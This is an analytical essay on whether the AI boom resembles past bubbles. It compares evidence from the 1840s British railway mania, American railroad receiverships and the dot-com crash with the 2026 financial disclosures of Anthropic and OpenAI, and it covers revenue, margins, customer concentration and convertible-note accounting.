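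People who subscribed to a new company in 1845 and sold on its first day of trading made an average of 107% on their deposit, after adjusting for market movements. The deposit was about a tenth of the share's full price, so they gained only around 10% of that price. Instalments also let companies start far more railways than investors had yet paid for. At the peak, almost 200 new companies were on the stock market, and the money they had collected would have fully financed fewer than 20.

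Instalments seem to have affected the number of new companies more than the price of their shares. *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that this disguised borrowing amplified the boom in new companies, and that later calls for payment pushed share prices down. But the new railways' shares did not look overpriced when Campbell compared them with those of companies in other industries, possibly because the supply of shares grew along with demand. Odlyzko's explanation of the losses does not require leverage. If investors expected far more traffic than the country could provide, fully paid shares would have disappointed them too.

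### Should investors have known better?

Odlyzko studied newspapers, pamphlets, letters and company documents from the time, and concludes that the mania is a clear case of an inefficient market. For several years, investors ignored trustworthy figures, available to them at the time, which showed that demand would fall short. He traces the mistake to an earlier railway boom in the mid-1830s. That boom had also collapsed, but a few years later many of its lines were doing well, and people concluded that the pessimists had been wrong.

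A rough calculation supports him on the scale of the error. Parliament authorised about 8,600 miles of railway between 1845 and 1847, on top of the 2,441 miles already open. If every mile had earned what the average mile earned in 1845, total revenue would have been £27.6 million, about four and a half times actual revenue that year. Companies never built some of these lines, but even in 1860, with 10,433 miles open and a much larger economy, the railways took in only £26.4 million.

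Campbell disagrees that investors were irrational. He compared the dividend yields of established railways with those of other large companies in each of 417 weeks. On current dividends alone, the railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but the overpricing disappeared once he allowed for how much dividends actually grew over the next several years. He concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted. They forecast the next few years well but the longer run badly, because it was hard to foresee the economic downturn and how far the network would expand, or to know that some companies had manipulated their accounts.

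The test shows less than it seems to, because a share is a claim on decades of dividends. If investors correctly predict a few good years but miss the long slump that follows, they still price the shares too high. The two researchers' underlying disagreement is about whether anyone could have foreseen the slump.

The timing of the fall gives some support to each of them. Prices dropped in the autumn of 1845, when newspapers filled with advertisements for new lines and the scale of the building plans became obvious. Investors were clearly paying attention, since they reacted well before dividends fell. But the established companies' shares stayed about 40% above their early 1843 level throughout 1846, while Parliament authorised another 4,538 miles. Those prices are harder to call reasonable than the prices of summer 1845, when much of the new construction was still unknown.

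They also disagree about who the investors were. Odlyzko describes most of them as new to share markets. Campbell and Turner checked this against subscriber lists that Parliament had printed. Women and clergymen, whom satirists of the time mocked as naive investors, had provided only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants had provided 30.7%. At least 30.6% of the Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares. Directors of established railways, who were among the people who knew the industry best, provided 15.3% of the capital for new railways.

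The subscription lists probably make the investors look more experienced than they were. The list from the peak of the boom leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and it doesn't show who bought shares from the first subscribers. Campbell and Turner partly trace these later buyers through the Great Western's shareholder records for 1843, 1845 and 1848. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely to have bought at high prices and still hold the shares in 1848, while merchants were more likely to have sold at a profit.

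Experienced investors can also be wrong, so their presence doesn't refute Odlyzko's main argument. It is more of a problem for Goldfarb and Kirsch, who treat an influx of inexperienced investors as one sign of a bubble.

### The American failures of 1873 and 1893

When an American railroad missed an interest payment, its bondholders could ask a court to put a receiver in charge, and the trains usually kept running. Receiverships therefore show whether large, established companies could pay their debts, though they don't measure falls in share prices.

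The Northern Pacific was a follower in 1873. Congress had chartered it to build from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, mostly through sparsely populated country. Its bonds paid 7.3% interest. When Jay Cooke's bank closed on 18 September 1873, the main line had reached only Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, and the company went bankrupt in 1875. By 1876 American railroads had defaulted on more than a third of their bonds by value. The Pennsylvania and the New York Central, two of the strongest companies, kept paying dividends, but the Erie, one of the oldest main lines, went into receivership in 1875.

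The failures of 1893 included many more of the leading railways. The Reading, the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe failed, and the Erie and the Northern Pacific failed again, although the Northern Pacific was by then a finished railway with substantial traffic. In the middle of 1894, receivers controlled a quarter of American track, about 40,800 miles belonging to 192 railroads. These railroads' shares and bonds totalled nearly $2.5 billion, also about a quarter of the industry's total.

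The industry's revenue had fallen by only about 12% in the year to June 1894, but a fall of that size can make a heavily indebted railroad fail. For example, a railroad with revenue of $100 million, running costs of $68 million and interest of $29 million would have $3 million left. If its revenue dropped by $12 million and it could cut only $8 million of costs, it would be $1 million short of the interest it owed.

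The Great Northern completed its line to the Pacific coast only in January 1893, later than the other northern routes, yet it stayed out of receivership. Its example shows that being new was not the most important factor.

### The three gaps in the railway record

The British railways had a very large revenue gap. In 1845 most new companies had no trains and therefore no sales. The established companies' revenue was growing fast and kept growing through the crash. Shareholders gained little from this growth, because the companies had to raise capital faster than they could earn profits on it. American railroads' revenue fell in the 1890s, but by much less than one would expect from the number of railroads that failed.

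**Price gap.** The British evidence is weak, since it rests on a rule of thumb and very few accounts, but it gives no sign that investors paid wildly more for new railways than for established ones, relative to later profits. Most new companies had no sales multiple, so the comparison uses the price of £100 of finished railway. An 1845 investment pamphlet quoted by Campbell advised that, at an interest rate of 4%, a share paying 6% on £100 of capital was worth £150. By the same rule the Great Western, which paid 8%, was worth £200. A typical new railway was priced at about 10% above its full cost, or £110, which is 55% of the figure for the Great Western and 73% of the figure for the line paying 6%. In 1850 the new companies' return on capital was 58% of the established companies'. Judged by that return, the new lines were priced about right against the Great Western and were somewhat expensive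 against an ordinary established line.

Campbell and Turner found that shares in new and established British railway companies gave similar returns, excluding the first day's gain on the new companies' shares. The new companies' final outcomes are hard to trace because by 1850 most of them had merged, leased out their lines or closed. Where an established company had bought or leased a new line, its shareholders went on bearing the losses.

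The American panic of 1873 came closer to producing a gap in outcomes between established and new railways, because the strongest lines kept paying dividends while many new ones defaulted. In the panic of 1893, large companies with established traffic failed too, and a company's debt mattered more to its survival than its age.

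## What dot-com accounts and share prices show

The leading companies of the dot-com boom sold to different kinds of customers. Cisco made the routers that direct traffic across the internet, and Lucent and Nortel made equipment for telephone and fibre networks. All three sold to other companies, many of them new and dependent on investors' money. Amazon sold books and other goods to the public, eBay charged fees on auctions, and Yahoo sold advertising on its website. The followers were several hundred small internet companies, most of them listed since the start of 1998.

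### Which leaders kept their sales

The table shows revenue and profit or loss after all costs and taxes, in billions of dollars. Cisco's financial year ends in July, and that of eToys, an online toy shop, ended in March.

| Company | Revenue 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | Net result 2000 | Net result 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 12.2 | 18.9 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
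| Amazon | 1.64 | 2.76 | 3.12 | 3.93 | 5.26 | −1.41 | −0.57 |
| eBay | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 2.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Yahoo | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.63 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| eToys | 0.03 | 0.15 | closed | – | – | −0.19 | – |

Amazon's and eBay's revenue grew every year. Amazon's slowest growth was 13%, in 2001, when its share price fell to less than 6% of its December 1999 peak. eBay's revenue rose fivefold between 2000 and 2003. Both companies served shoppers who were spending their own money, so they lost few customers when start-ups failed. Those failures also removed some of Amazon's competitors.

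Amazon did not have a profitable year until 2003. It had raised about $670 million by selling bonds in February 2000, a few weeks before the market peaked. Without that money, it might have had to look for new investors while the market was falling.

Yahoo's revenue fell 35% in 2001. Internet start-ups had bought much of its advertising with their investors' money. When the investors stopped funding them, many of the start-ups closed and others cut their budgets. Yahoo's revenue passed its 2000 level in 2003, partly because it had bought other companies.

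Cisco's annual figures don't show how suddenly its sales fell in 2001. Its annual report shows revenue up 18% in the year to July 2001, but quarterly sales fell 36% between the January and July quarters. They went from $6.7 billion in the three months to January (Cisco, 2002) to $4.73 billion in the three months to April (Cisco, 2001) and $4.3 billion in the three months to July (CNN Money, *Cisco's profit slides*, 2001).

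Some components had been scarce during the boom, so Cisco had stockpiled them and committed to buying more. It took a $2.25 billion charge for parts it no longer expected to use and announced it would cut about 6,000 jobs. According to figures in its annual report, Cisco went from an operating profit of $3.2 billion to an operating loss of $2.0 billion in a year.

Lucent and Nortel did worse because they depended more on telephone companies. Lucent's sales fell from about $29 billion in its 2000 fiscal year to $8.5 billion in 2003, and Nortel's fell from about $30 billion to about $10 billion.

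### Loans to customers

Equipment makers had financed some of these sales themselves. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell $100 million of switches, which cost it $60 million to make, to a new telephone company with little cash.

1. The manufacturer lends the telephone company $100 million.
2. The telephone company spends the loan on the switches. The manufacturer records $100 million of revenue and $40 million of gross profit, although it has so far paid out $60 million and has only a promise of repayment.
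3. The telephone company spends its investors' money on staff and marketing, and needs more of it until it has enough subscribers.
4. Investors refuse to provide more, and the telephone company goes bankrupt.
5. The manufacturer recovers, say, $20 million and writes off the other $80 million. Its $40 million profit has become a $40 million loss. It also gets no more orders from this customer, and the bankrupt company's switches may go on sale second-hand.

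Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless data connections to businesses. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

Accounting rules limit how much revenue a seller can record when repayment is doubtful. Cisco deducted $3.0 billion of "sales adjustments" in the year to July 2001, up from $1.4 billion the year before. These were mainly reserves for leases and loans, postponed revenue, and sales to distributors. Cisco did not specify in its report how much of the increase came from customer loans, so readers can't use it to work out how much of its growth Cisco financed itself.

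A supplier's loan to a customer can be sensible, since the supplier may understand the customer's business better than a bank does, but it makes the supplier's revenue a poor test of demand. Lucent's sales to Winstar did not show whether Winstar's eventual subscribers would pay enough to cover the cost of the network. Investors in AI face a similar problem when suppliers put money into their own customers.

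### Unused fibre

Telephone and network companies also borrowed from banks and bondholders to lay optical fibre. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused, but this does not mean that the same share of the money was wasted. Most of the cost of a long fibre route is digging the trench and getting permission. Extra strands cost comparatively little, so it makes sense to bury many more than the company needs at first.

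For example, a company that expects to need ten strands might lay 100. If its forecast is right, 90% of the fibre will be unused. If better equipment then lets each strand carry ten times as much data, one strand will be enough and 99% of the fibre will be unused, even though demand matches the forecast. Equipment improved in this way in the 1990s, as manufacturers learned to send many colours of light down the same strand.

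The bankruptcies are better evidence that companies had built too much. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre network, failed in January 2002 because it couldn't earn enough from it to pay its debts. The spare capacity then hurt equipment makers, because companies with unused fibre had little reason to build more routes. The railways had a milder version of this problem, as their total revenue rose while revenue per mile fell.

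### What investors paid for a dollar of sales

The Nasdaq index peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) puts Cisco's market value that day at $456 billion. It gives Amazon's market value as 88 times its book value, which is the value of the shareholders' stake recorded in the company's accounts. Amazon's book value was about $266 million, so its market value was about $23 billion.

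The next table uses values calculated this way and, for eToys, the February 2000 value of $7.7 billion. The first multiple is based on the accounting year that ended closest to the peak. The last column compares each share's highest price with its lowest in the crash.

| Company | Market value | Sales multiple | Value / 2003 sales | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $456bn | 24 | 24 | 89% |
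| Amazon | $23bn | 14 | 4 | 94% |
| eBay | $24bn | 106 | 11 | over 75% |
| Yahoo | $99bn | 168 | 61 | 97% |
| eToys | $7.7bn | 51 | – | 100% |

Investors paid more per dollar of sales for eBay and Yahoo than for eToys, but less for Amazon and Cisco, so there was no consistent price gap. Part of the difference between eBay and eToys was reasonable. A dollar of eBay's revenue could produce much more profit because eBay collected fees without owning the goods, while eToys had to buy, store and ship toys.

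Whether Amazon or eBay looked more expensive also depended on the measure. Amazon was three times as expensive as eBay relative to book value, with a ratio of 88 against 28, but eBay was about seven times as expensive as Amazon relative to sales. Amazon's past losses had used up most of its book value, which raised its price-to-book ratio for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

Amazon and eToys are the fairest pair to compare, since both were online shops with thin margins. Investors paid about 3.6 times as much per dollar of sales for eToys, the follower, as for Amazon. But eToys was growing faster, with sales up fivefold in its last full year against 2.7-fold for Amazon in 1999. If both had kept up those rates, eToys's faster growth would have made up for its higher multiple in about two years. Investors who expected that were wrong, and there were good reasons to doubt it, but they could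 not have known this from the multiples alone.

In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) ranked all Nasdaq shares by price-to-sales ratio each month from 1998 to 2000 and divided them into five equal groups. The group with the highest ratios quadrupled in value in about two years up to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year. The other groups rose and fell much less.

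A high sales multiple was therefore a good warning sign, but it did not distinguish leaders from followers. About 90% of internet shares were in the most expensive group, and so were the large equipment makers Cisco, Sun Microsystems and EMC.

### Companies that changed their names

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found clearer signs of mispricing among small companies. It studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names, such as those ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained an average of 74% more than expected from the market's movement. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as genuine online businesses, and the gains did not soon disappear.

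A new name does not change last year's sales, so a 74% gain in the share price raises the sales multiple by 74%. This makes the gain easier to interpret, because there is no need to estimate how much growth the price should reflect. Investors could still learn something from a name change, such as that managers plan to enter a new business, but this is hard to believe of companies that stayed in their old one. Pástor and Veronesi, who defend the prices of the time, cite the study as a good example of apparent irrationality.

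Most of these companies were very small and their shares traded little, so a few eager buyers could move the price. The study doesn't show that investors made the same mistake about Cisco or Amazon.

### Why pessimists did not bring prices down

In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson tested the disagreement theory of bubbles on Morgan Stanley's list of 400 internet companies. The list excluded companies with large non-internet businesses, such as Cisco and Microsoft. Shares of the companies on the list returned over 1,000% from early 1998 to February 2000.

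The first evidence is the cost of borrowing shares. A short seller leaves the money from the sale with the lender of the shares and earns interest on it. The lender pays less interest when the shares are hard to borrow. In February 2000, the average rate was 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for others. For the 5% of internet shares that were hardest to borrow, lenders paid almost no interest.

Option prices also suggest that short selling was difficult. An investor can imitate a share by buying an option to purchase it at a fixed price, selling an option that lets someone else sell it at that price, and setting aside enough cash for the purchase. If the share costs $100 and the imitation costs $90, a short seller can sell the share, buy the imitation and keep the $10. If short selling were easy, such trades would soon remove the difference. But even after trading costs, Ofek and Richardson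 found that the share cost more than the imitation in 36% of the cases they checked for internet companies, compared with 24% for other companies.

An extra cost of about one percentage point a year seems too small to stop someone from selling a share short if they expect it to lose nine-tenths of its value. The risk of selling too early was probably more important. Ofek and Richardson's index of internet shares rose from 200 to 830 in the twelve months to November 1999. Someone who sold $100 of these shares short at the start of that period and held the position would have been down $315 by the end.

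#### When insiders became free to sell

When a company lists its shares, founders, staff and early backers usually promise not to sell theirs for a set period, often six months. Ofek and Richardson treat the end of this lock-up as an experiment, because it suddenly frees these people to sell. They followed 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000.

The shares fell 8.6% relative to other internet shares between ten days before the lock-up ended and ten days after. Trading more than doubled around the day it ended. In the following months, about four insiders per company sold shares each month, up from fewer than one before. Investors knew the date in advance, so the fall is hard to explain if prices already reflected the pessimists' views.

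For the period before the crash, Ofek and Richardson estimate the longer-term effect of a lock-up ending at about a third of the share price over six months. Most of that effect comes from the shares no longer outperforming the internet index, which they had been beating by 0.23% a day before their lock-ups ended. Someone who bought ten days after a lock-up ended did about as well as the index over the following months.

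The researchers also think that expiring lock-ups help explain why the whole market turned. By the summer of 2000, insiders had become free to sell almost $300 billion of internet shares, and companies were issuing new shares as well. The index fell from 1,030 to 430 in March and April 2000, when sales of new and unlocked shares were rising most steeply.

The timing of the crash fits the lock-up explanation, but a single coincidence doesn't establish the cause. The explanation also fits later entrants better than the leaders. Cisco had been listed since 1990, Yahoo since 1996 and Amazon since 1997, so their lock-ups had ended years before the crash. Their shares still fell about as far as other dot-com shares, and lock-ups could have contributed to those falls only indirectly, by frightening investors in the whole sector.

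#### Hedge funds that bought

Brunnermeier and Nagel used quarterly filings to study the share holdings of 53 hedge fund managers, who should have been well placed to bet against the bubble. In March 2000 these managers had 31% of their share portfolios in the most expensive group of Nasdaq shares, which made up 21% of the whole market. The filings don't include short positions, so the researchers also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. They found no sign that the funds were offsetting their exposure.

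The hedge fund managers seem to have known that the shares were overpriced. Of the expensive shares that peaked in 1999 or 2000, 38% peaked before the first quarter of 2000, 28% during it and 34% after it. The funds tended to sell each share before it collapsed and move into others that were still rising. Their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, although three years of data is too little to rule out luck.

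Tiger Management sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999 and lost client money as a result. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in one of its main funds in the last three months of that year. In March 2000, the month the market peaked, Tiger announced that it was closing. Soros Fund Management, by contrast, raised technology's share of its portfolio from under 20% to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999 and attracted new money until prices fell.

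Experienced investors helped to push up dot-com share prices, as they probably had in the railway mania, so the usual picture of amateurs buying from professionals is only partly right. Ofek and Richardson did find that institutions owned a smaller part of the typical internet company than of other companies, 26% against 40%. But *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), which covers technology shares more widely, found that institutions bought more of the new shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. Institutions then sold heavily that month, while individuals bought faster.

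### The case that prices were rational

Ofek and Richardson calculated from share prices that investors must have expected internet companies' profits to grow by about 3,000% in ten years, or 41% a year, according to slides by Brunnermeier and Nagel. The calculation assumed that the companies already had the profit margins of older businesses and that investors wanted no return for ten years.

Pástor and Veronesi object that such calculations treat future growth as a single known number. In a standard formula, a share's price divided by next year's dividend equals 1 / (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. If r is 20%, a price of 50 times next year's dividend implies that dividends grow 18% a year.

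Suppose investors are unsure about g and consider every rate within a range equally likely, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The average of 1 / (r − g) then reaches 50 when expected growth is only 13.06%. As in Pástor and Veronesi's later model of technological revolutions, uncertainty makes the shares more valuable.

The example depends heavily on the highest growth rates in its range. The rates run from about 6.1% to 19.99%, and at the top the formula gives a price of several thousand times the dividend. Growth rates above 19% make up 7% of the range but account for 62% of the average price. A buyer at that average price is mostly paying for a small chance of growth that no company could sustain forever.

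Pástor and Veronesi's full model is less extreme, because it assumes that competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits, after 20 years on average for the Nasdaq as a whole and 15 years for a single company. It also assumes that investors wanted 3% a year more from shares in general than from safe loans, and that they expected Nasdaq companies' return on book value to be 3 percentage points higher than that of older companies. If investors were sure of those 3 points, the model gives a ratio of market value to book value of only 4.87, whereas the Nasdaq's actual ratio on 10 March 2000 was 8.55. The model gives 8.55 if investors' estimate of the 3 points had a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

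To check whether that much uncertainty is plausible, the researchers compare the yearly price volatility in the model, 47%, with the actual volatility, which was between 41% and 47% depending on the period. They conclude that the prices could have been rational, though they don't claim that every investor was.

The results vary widely by company. Microsoft, Intel and Dell needed no extra profitability over older companies to justify their prices, while Cisco and Yahoo needed 4 points a year and Amazon about 10. Yahoo's price implied a one in 152 chance that it would be as profitable as Microsoft had been over the previous 12 years, which the researchers consider reasonable. Amazon made its first profit in 2003, a year earlier than the model's middle forecast.

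For eBay, the model fit best with an expected profitability 2 points below that of older companies. The share price was so volatile that the model implies enormous uncertainty about the company's future, enough on its own to justify the price. The method is least convincing here, because investors who keep reselling a share to each other as opinions shift also make its price volatile. High volatility therefore fits a bubble as well as it fits rational uncertainty.

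The model also values each company separately, so it cannot detect a big market delusion.

Still, Pástor and Veronesi are right that the crash alone doesn't prove that investors had been foolish. Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from about 10% in the 1990s to about −20% in 2001, so investors had plenty of bad news to react to. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) uses their work to predict that the valuation ratios of AI-linked shares will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

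### How the three gaps turned out

Large revenue gaps between companies were ordinary in the dot-com boom. Amazon's sales in 2000 were 18 times those of eToys in the year to March 2000, and Amazon and eBay kept growing throughout the crash. Strong sales at the leading AI companies would therefore not distinguish the present boom from that one. Cisco and Yahoo also had large and fast-growing sales at the peak, but their sales fell by a third within about a year because their customers had been spending investors' money. Distinguishing the two booms therefore requires knowing who the leading AI companies' customers are and where those customers get their cash.

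The evidence for a price gap is mixed. eToys was much more expensive than Amazon, and investors overpaid for some very small companies, as the name changes show. But eBay and Yahoo had higher sales multiples than eToys, and the most expensive fifth of the Nasdaq included both leaders and followers. Investors generally paid a premium for technology companies, but there is no good evidence that they regularly paid more for the weaker ones after allowing for growth.

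Share prices of large and small internet companies fell by similar amounts during the crash. Ofek and Richardson's index gives every company the same weight, so it mostly reflects the small ones. By the end of 2000 it had lost all its gains since the start of 1998, a fall of about 90% from its peak. Cisco's shares fell 89%, Amazon's 94% and Yahoo's 97%, although they did not reach their lows until 2001 or 2002. Only eBay's fell noticeably less.

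The leaders' share prices separated from the followers' later, and at different speeds. eBay's was back near its peak by the end of 2003, while Cisco's did not close above its March 2000 level until December 2025. This comparison overstates how well the leaders did, because Amazon, eBay and Yahoo are the companies people remember. A list of leaders drawn up in 1999 might well have included Excite@Home, a Yahoo rival that had revenue of about $600 million in 2000 and went bankrupt in October 2001.

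## What the frontier labs' accounts show

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the frontier labs' finances only from leaks, company announcements and estimates. On 26 October, Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited third-quarter results. OpenAI has filed a prospectus only confidentially, so its figures still come from leaked accounts and press reports.

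Readers can use the figures to check whether the sales are profitable and whose money pays for them. The same check would have been useful for Cisco and Yahoo in 2000.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how Anthropic spent money in 2026, in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and margins are calculated by subtracting later quarters from totals for longer periods.

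| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |
| Computing / revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |

The adjusted margin excludes non-cash donations and staff pay in shares. Paying staff in shares still costs investors, because it gives staff part of the company, so the unadjusted margin is the stricter measure.

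In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, it spent 58 cents and made an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the loss. It rented $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and it recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. If computing had stayed at 48% of revenue, it would have made about $1.1 billion even with the charge. The adjusted margin excludes the donations but still fell, largely because of the expensive short-term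 computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been 52%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company's models had fallen behind its rivals' for a while, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. There was little sign of that by the end of October. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue rose 23% between July and October, from $65 billion to $80 billion.

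More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This suggests that if Anthropic cut back on training for long, its customers would have reason to go elsewhere.

### How much is left after serving customers

Readers can't calculate Anthropic's gross margin directly from its computing costs, because these include training new models (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO*). After all computing costs, Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Its gross margin must be higher than these figures unless it has other large direct costs.

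SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, estimates the gross margin on serving customers at 85%, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. If that is right, $15 of the $58 that Anthropic spent on computing for every $100 of sales in the third quarter went on serving customers, and the other $43 must have gone on training, research and similar work. However, Sacra warns that the published ratio of revenue to computing costs does not establish a gross margin.

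Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That now looks too low, since more than half of revenue remained even after training costs.

At the 85% margin, each extra sale looks very profitable. But if customers leave whenever a lab stops releasing better models, training is a regular cost of keeping them, and the 42% margin is closer to what the company has left for salaries and everything else.

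### Anthropic's customers and cash

Yahoo was vulnerable in 2000 because many of its advertisers were start-ups living on investors' money. Anthropic's revenue comes from a wide range of customers. No single customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together provided about 25%, or roughly $8 billion. Their share was lower in the third quarter, at 21%.

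About 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, and they accounted for 74% of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, so enforcing those rules would lose it some sales.

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who together spent $1 million in a quarter a year ago now spends about $9 million a quarter, even after some of them left. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the 900% applied to every customer, about three-quarters of third-quarter revenue would have come from customers Anthropic had a year earlier.

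These counts sort customers by how much they spend and give little information about where the money comes from. A bank that pays from its profits is counted the same way as a coding start-up that pays from its last funding round. The spending can also stop quickly, because 79% of revenue comes from charges for usage and only 21% from subscriptions.

Some customers have already shifted from Anthropic to OpenAI. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a maker of personnel software, and OpenAI's did 16%. OpenAI's models have since overtaken Anthropic's there, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, which describes OpenAI's efforts to undercut Anthropic on price. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

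Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from share-based pay and the donation charges, which reduce profit but use no cash.

Anthropic used very little of this cash for capital spending, only $482 million in the first half of the year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), because it rents nearly all its computing. It has begun to buy chips for some data centres that other companies run, so its capital spending is likely to rise a lot.

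### Why the net loss was $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, more than three times its revenue. Operating losses made up about 1% of the net loss, and nearly all the rest came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar arrangements.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. A small example shows how a company can report a loss on one without paying anything:

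1. An investor lends a company $100. The note can be exchanged for ten shares, which are worth $10 each at the time.
2. The company does well, and its shares rise to $30. The investor's note is now a claim on shares worth $300.
3. Under fair-value accounting, the company records the note at its current value. What it owes has risen from $100 to $300, so it reports a loss of $200.
4. The investor exchanges the note for the ten shares. The $300 debt disappears from the accounts, and the company has never paid out the $200.

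The loss therefore grows as the company's valuation rises. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments produced $94.3 billion of the nine-month loss. Similar accounting for agreements to sell notes added another $8.8 billion in the first half of the year. Together, these make up about $103 billion of the $104 billion loss.

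The charge reflects a transfer between investors. In the example, the company gave up ten shares for $100 when it could later have sold them for $300, so its other shareholders own less of it than if it had waited. But the charge doesn't show that Anthropic's operations lose money, and it should not recur once the notes convert to shares. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice.

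### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's most complete accounts are the audited ones for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. The net loss was $60.4 billion, so most of OpenAI's loss also came from items outside its operations, but the operating loss alone was 160% of revenue. Close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of its computing.

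Press reports put OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. It therefore lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic, on its own adjusted basis, made 15 cents. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Part of the gap probably comes from the cost of serving free users, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and most people use chatbots for free.

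OpenAI's run-rate revenue also stayed flat at about $50 billion through November, according to the same reporting. A company with losses like these can become profitable if its revenue grows faster than its costs, as Anthropic's did in the year to mid-2026, but if its revenue stays flat, it has to cut spending.

### Counting a sale through a cloud company

Comparing the two labs' revenue is complicated because customers can buy the models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. A lab that uses gross accounting records everything the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, while a lab that uses net accounting records only the money it receives. The choice is supposed to depend on whether the lab or the cloud company controls the service before it reaches the customer.

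Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the computing costs the lab $40.

| | Gross accounting | Net accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of computing | $40 | $40 |
| Gross profit | $60 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Cloud company's part, as a selling cost | $20 | – |
| Left for the lab's other costs | $40 | $40 |

The lab has $40 left either way, but gross accounting gives it more revenue and a higher gross margin. Anthropic uses the gross method and counts its partners' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI uses the net method for sales that Microsoft makes.

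OpenAI's run-rate revenue is $68 billion if one counts these sales gross and about $50 billion if one counts them net. Customers pay the other $18 billion, but OpenAI never receives it. Anthropic's $80 billion in October was 18% more than OpenAI's gross figure, which is the fairer comparison, and 60% more than its net figure. When Parekh compared the labs on 26 November, he gave OpenAI a run rate of about $70 billion, presumably gross.

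The accounting method changes OpenAI's loss as a share of revenue but not in dollars, so part of the difference between the two labs' margins also comes from accounting.

### Growth compared with the forecasts

Early in 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared how fast each lab's run-rate revenue had grown since reaching $1 billion. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. Epoch calculated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the middle of 2026 if both trends held, and by August it had.

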